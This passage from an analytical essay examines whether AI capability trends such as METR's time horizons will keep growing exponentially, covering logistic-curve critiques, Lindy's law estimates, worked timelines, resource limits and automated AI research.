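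The intervals became so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so METR warned that measurements above that level were unreliable. A doubling time is easier to estimate than a horizon, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers had been unusually fast or slow.

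METR's new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), uses much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot.

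### A logistic curve fitted in early 2026

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a slowdown at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to data on the 15 leading models from 2019 to November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

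On past data, the logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the logistic curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising this same error, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Without the logarithm, a 10% error is 24 seconds for a model with a four-minute horizon and almost 14 minutes for GPT-5, so the logistic fit depended mainly on a few models from 2025, whose horizons had risen in nearly a straight line.

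METR had rejected logistic fits because it saw no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. This logistic fit, like many other early ones, put the inflection point close to the latest data.

A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection date, so a curve that passes close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes must have a ceiling below about four and a half hours. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR published a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but that model was not among the paper's 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed within two weeks of the paper, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least three and a half times the ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in its list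 of wrong predictions that a trend would flatten.

Ge and colleagues wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts were, not to make a rigorous one. They tested all their curves on the same data they had used to fit them, because 15 models were too few to hold any back. The later measurements refute their simple logistic curve, but not their point that several curves can fit the same short history.

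They also proposed a more interesting model, in which AI progress is the product of two S-curves:

horizon = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is the basic language model's ability and r is the contribution of reasoning, meaning training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each effect. OpenAI introduced the first widely used reasoning model in September 2024.

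When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If two S-curves each start out growing at a continuous rate of 50% a year, their product grows at 100% while both are far from their ceilings, at 50% after the first levels off, and at almost zero after the second does. As with stacked S-curves, growth continues only if new curves keep starting. Ge and colleagues therefore read METR's forecast as a bet that breakthroughs will keep arriving, and leave others to judge how likely that is.

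Their fit put the inflection point for the basic models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. METR's measurements from spring 2026 came too early to test the flattening, although the models' horizons were well above METR's old trend and so probably above both forecasts. The exponential gains METR reported in November are evidence against a plateau, but they don't show whether reasoning kept improving or something else took over. The idea of multiplied S-curves could therefore still be right even if the dates were wrong.

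### Whether every doubling is the same size

A straight line on METR's chart suggests steady progress only if each doubling of task length is about equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that could bend to fit the data but never fall. They fitted the curve to some groups of related tasks and tested it on the others, where it predicted success better than the straight line did.

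The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. The objection mainly affects systems from the period of GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and had a horizon of about four minutes by METR's estimate, because small improvements could raise the horizon of such a system a lot.

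This criticism does not undermine the exponential growth itself, which Nguyen and Fithian state they do not challenge. They also estimated each system's ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how capable AI systems are at software tasks, even where "minutes of human work" is a misleading name for the units.

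The old and new methods nearly agree for the newest systems. The flat region cannot explain why growth sped up, because growth since early 2025 took place above it, where each doubling is harder. The same reasoning makes longer extrapolations less secure, since METR's original tasks ran to about 30 hours and difficulty could flatten again, or rise steeply, for tasks that take weeks.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

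METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. Companies can train AI systems on such problems by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. METR's November assessment therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports.

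In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that well-known charts of AI time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long as either company's. METR had not measured the estimated horizons directly. They were converted from scores on a different index, so conversion error may explain part of the gap.

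A shorter horizon on real work is not in itself evidence against the trend. METR has long warned that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, and it found similar exponential growth in several other fields. If horizons on test tasks and real work both doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 20 months behind. But Naam reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle the matter, but if the difference in growth rates persists, forecasts that apply METR's trend to ordinary work will overshoot by more each year.

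## What the record implies for AI timelines

The collections of old forecasts don't show how often exponential trends end, so a forecaster who wants the probability that an AI trend will end has to estimate it another way. One option is a rule that uses only the trend's age. Another is to model what drives the growth and estimate how long each driver can last.

### Lindy's law

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the writer Scott Alexander argues that people who know nothing about a trend's causes should fall back on Lindy's law and expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. His example is a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. An eruption within the next hour is likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but would be an astonishing coincidence if the last one was 100,000 years ago.

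The formula follows from assuming that we have come across the trend at a random moment in its life. Let L be its total lifetime and T its age today. The fraction T/L is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend survives at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T/L is no more than T/(T + t). A random number between 0 and 1 falls below that value with probability

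P = T/(T + t)

The derivation also assumes that we had no idea of the timescale beforehand, so a lifetime of 10 to 20 years seemed as likely as one of 100 to 200.

The geyser that erupted ten minutes ago has a 60/70, or 86%, chance of erupting again in the next hour. For AI, Alexander counts seven years from 2019, which many people treat as the start of language model scaling, and calculates a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The table shows how much this probability depends on the starting date.

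| Start of the trend | Age (years) | Lasts 2 more years | Lasts 5 more | Lasts 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 | 88% | 74% | 58% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 78% | 58% | 41% |
| 2024, when growth sped up | 3 | 60% | 38% | 23% |

There is a good case for the last row. Alexander writes that a trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape, and METR's time horizons began doubling faster in about 2024. But that change was an acceleration, and the next one could be too. The formula gives the chance of any change, which is higher than the chance of a slowdown.

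Alexander says the trend should last another seven years "on average". Seven years is the median, but the mean is infinite. The formula gives a seven-year-old trend a 7% chance of lasting another 93 years and a 0.7% chance of lasting another 993, and these unlikely but very long durations raise the mean without limit.

### Testing the rule on old trends

When Stine published his speed curve in 1961, powered flight was 58 years old. The last jet speed record was set 15 years later, and Lindy's law would have given a 21% chance of the trend ending that soon. By 2000, processor clock rates had been rising for 29 years. They stalled in 2004, and Lindy's law would have given a 12% chance of that trend ending within four years.

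These cases can't refute the rule, because they are famous for having ended. Under the rule, about 12 of every 100 trends that are 29 years old will end within four years, and a history of failed forecasts will consist largely of those 12. The four-year window was also chosen in hindsight. In 2000, Intel was forecasting up to ten years ahead, and the rule implies a 26% chance that a trend of that age will end within ten years.

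A fair test would list every technology that was improving exponentially in some past year, such as 1980, and count how many stopped doing so within a given time. The cost databases used by Farmer and Lafond, and by Nagy and colleagues, can't replace this test because they leave out many of the technologies whose progress stopped or reversed.

Although untested, Lindy's law would have helped some planners. In 1972 American utilities were assuming that twelve years of rapid growth in demand would continue, and were ordering plants that took ten years to build. The rule would have given a 45% chance that the growth would end before those plants opened. That was reason enough for a utility to keep the option of building less, even without foreseeing the oil embargo.

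The assumption that people make forecasts at random moments in a period of rapid growth is doubtful, though. If they mostly make them late in the period, as the internet forecasters did, the rule overstates how long the growth will last.

### A worked timeline

Turning a time horizon into a date takes a starting value, a threshold and a doubling time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that METR's November assessment put the longest horizons, including that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is 40 hours and a working month about 167, so the calculation for a one-month task is

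doublings needed = log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.06

time needed = 2.06 × 3.6 ≈ 7.4 months

If we count from METR's publication on 20 November 2026, AI systems would complete half of all month-long test tasks by July 2027. The next table varies the threshold and the doubling time, and applies Lindy's law with two ages for the trend.

| Task length | Doubling time (months) | Date reached | Chance the trend lasts, if 7 years old | If 3 years old |
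|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.6 | July 2027 | 92% | 83% |
| One month | 7 | February 2028 | 85% | 71% |
| One year | 3.6 | July 2028 | 81% | 64% |
| One year | 7 | March 2030 | 68% | 48% |
| Three years | 3.6 | January 2029 | 76% | 58% |
| Three years | 7 | February 2031 | 62% | 42% |

Horizons have doubled about every 3.6 months only recently, so that rate belongs with the younger age. The percentages slightly understate the chance of reaching each task length by the date shown, because a trend that speeds up reaches that length early.

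An error in the starting value shifts the forecast dates less than an error in the doubling time. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered possible in the starting value is 1.2 doublings, which moves every date in the 3.6-month rows by only about four months. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis could not rule out one source of error in the doubling time. If METR hired stronger professionals for its harder tasks, they would have finished those tasks sooner than the professionals hired for the easier ones would have, and the measured doubling time would be off.

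For ordinary work, however, the forecast depends heavily on the starting value. Faisal cites Naam's estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Going from 16 minutes to a month takes 9.3 doublings. Even at 3.6 months per doubling, that would take until September 2029, or longer if the slower growth that Naam reports continues.

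The practical meaning of a given horizon is also unclear. METR explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up. A month-long task has to be a single project in which later steps depend on what went wrong earlier. An AI system that can do half of these projects might transform a software company, or it might need so much checking that the company still hires as many people.

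The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has tried to estimate the time horizon at which AI could replace programmers. Its milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. If the horizon doubles every four months, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months.

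By August the group had less faith in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up, since a speed-up of one means no help, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If engineers go from working 1.5 times as fast to working twice as fast, the remainder has doubled from 0.5 to 1. This measure is closer to the outcome that matters, but the forecaster still has to choose a threshold and assume that the trend continues.

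### Limits on chips, power, data and money

Alexander recommends Lindy's law only for people who reject every model of the causes, and agrees that a good model is better. An engineer in the 1960s could have estimated how fast jets could fly, and an economist could have judged whether any government would pay for something faster. AI forecasters know what data centres cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding new kinds of training data, or why larger models perform better so reliably.

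In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 companies could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training took. It expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by the supply of advanced chips. If the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes about six years, so on these figures the trend could last until around the end of the decade. The estimate predates the first widely used reasoning models, which changed how companies spend their computing power.

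Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. This would limit one method of training models, much as the wavelength of light limits one method of making chips. Developers can also train models on text that other models generate, or on problems whose answers a program can check.

The limit set by money is easier to calculate. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, spending must grow about 3.2 times a year for computing power to grow 4.5 times a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $100 billion in four years and about $1 trillion in six. The date when growth becomes unaffordable depends little on the exact spending ceiling, because a tenfold larger budget would sustain the trend for only two more years.

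Some of the growth since 2024 may also have been a one-off gain. Companies greatly increased the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for correct answers. They could multiply that share quickly while it was small, but once reinforcement learning uses much of the total, its computing power can't keep growing faster than the total does.

None of these limits would necessarily stop AI systems from improving, because better algorithms get more from the same chips. If computing power grew more slowly, progress would depend more on research, which AI is beginning to do.

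### Automated AI research

If AI systems speed up AI research, the faster research leads to better systems, which speed up research further. Researchers call a strong version of this loop recursive self-improvement. Jets never helped engineers design faster jets in this way.

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

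Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. The finding also covers only one company over about a year, and progress can be faster in a given year for reasons other than AI.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless changed its forecasts considerably. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration and calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human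 researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

A feedback loop would shorten the worked timeline. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Systems would then reach one-year tasks in about 16 months instead of 20. After 36 months the horizon would be infinite, just as Stine's curve had travel speed becoming infinite in 1982. AI research does have a mechanism for feedback, since AI systems can help develop better ones, while Stine had no mechanism by which fast vehicles produced faster ones. But the infinite value still comes from the formula, and something must interrupt the acceleration before the horizon gets there.

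Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links to see which could fail. More capable AI has to provide more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce more capable AI. Davidson considers the first link much stronger than before, because a moderate gain in capability greatly increased the amount of useful research labour.

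The second link is less certain. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers would still have to share the available chips. Davidson argues that doubling the pace without hitting this limit rules out the most pessimistic views, but that chips could still run short somewhat later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers couldn't discover them without larger training runs. Davidson therefore came to think it much more likely that AI research will soon be automated, but only moderately more likely that this will set off an explosion in capabilities.

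The third link faces the problem Bloom and colleagues found in chipmaking, where each doubling took more researchers than the last. The loop accelerates only if each improvement in AI adds research effort faster than the next improvement becomes harder to find.

Research also involves judgement, which AI systems are worse at. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

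The limit on speeding up programs by running them on many cores applies to research too. If a fifth of research time goes to decisions that only people can make, research can become at most five times as fast. A twofold speed-up is compatible with such a limit. But the human share may be shrinking. Faisal reports that a year ago every model was "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations for METR, and that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar".

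### How quickly institutions change

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine when society feels the effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues do not regard such delays as fixed, and want researchers to ask how to make trials faster, including by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

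Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that its use in safety-critical areas lags decades behind invention.

Concorde and fusion power provide some support for the view that AI time horizons could keep doubling while hospitals and courts change slowly. In both cases, the measured trend was real, but forecasters were wrong about what would follow from it.

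On the other hand, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. A company can buy AI tools long before it reorganises its work around them, but this growth is still hard to reconcile with the idea that institutions are holding back every kind of use.

Institutional delay also matters least inside AI companies. They write their own rules, need no regulator's approval to change how they do research, and employ people keen to use the newest systems. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about institutions slowing adoption in hospitals even if Davidson's feedback loop is already running at Anthropic. Forecasters should give institutional delay little weight when estimating when AI research will be automated, but a lot when estimating the same for most office work.

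### Which reference class AI belongs to

Lindy's law treats AI as a trend about which nobody knows anything. A forecaster who knows what kind of trend it is can adjust the formula with an exponent, a:

P = (T/(T + t))^a

At any given age, a trend with a = 2 is twice as likely to end in the next short interval as Lindy's law implies, and one with a = 0.5 is half as likely. The table applies this to a three-year-old trend, using the fast doubling time from the worked timeline.

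| a | Lasts until one-month tasks (0.6 years) | Lasts until one-year tasks (1.7 years) | Lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 80% | 48% |
| 1 (Lindy's law) | 83% | 64% | 23% |
| 2 | 69% | 41% | 5% |

The choice of reference class makes a modest difference over the next seven months and a tenfold difference over ten years. Forecasters can't use the famous cases to estimate *a*, for the same reason they can't use them to test Lindy's law. They have to argue for a reference class by how closely its trends resemble AI progress.

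AI resembles the information technologies, which have improved fastest and for longest. A company can copy a trained model at almost no cost, and researchers can test many small changes without building a new factory. This suggests a low value of *a*.

Training the largest models resembles building tokamaks in that each generation costs several times as much as the last and needs its own power supply. But unlike fusion researchers, AI companies can sell each generation, as chipmakers did. The comparison with fusion would be much closer if AI revenue stopped growing while costs kept rising.

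The time horizon, like the jet speed record or the clock rate, measures peak performance. Such measures can stall while the technology remains useful and becomes cheaper. AI could follow the same course, with horizons levelling off at a few months while prices fall and millions more people use the systems. Forecasters should therefore use different reference classes for the spread of AI and for its maximum ability.

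AI's own history is also an ambiguous reference class. Funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, periods known as AI winters, but chess programs kept improving through both. Forecasts made since 2022 have mostly been too low, which is evidence against an imminent slowdown, but they cover only a few years of one boom. Spaceflight forecasts had also been too low for years when Stine decided to trust the steepest curve.
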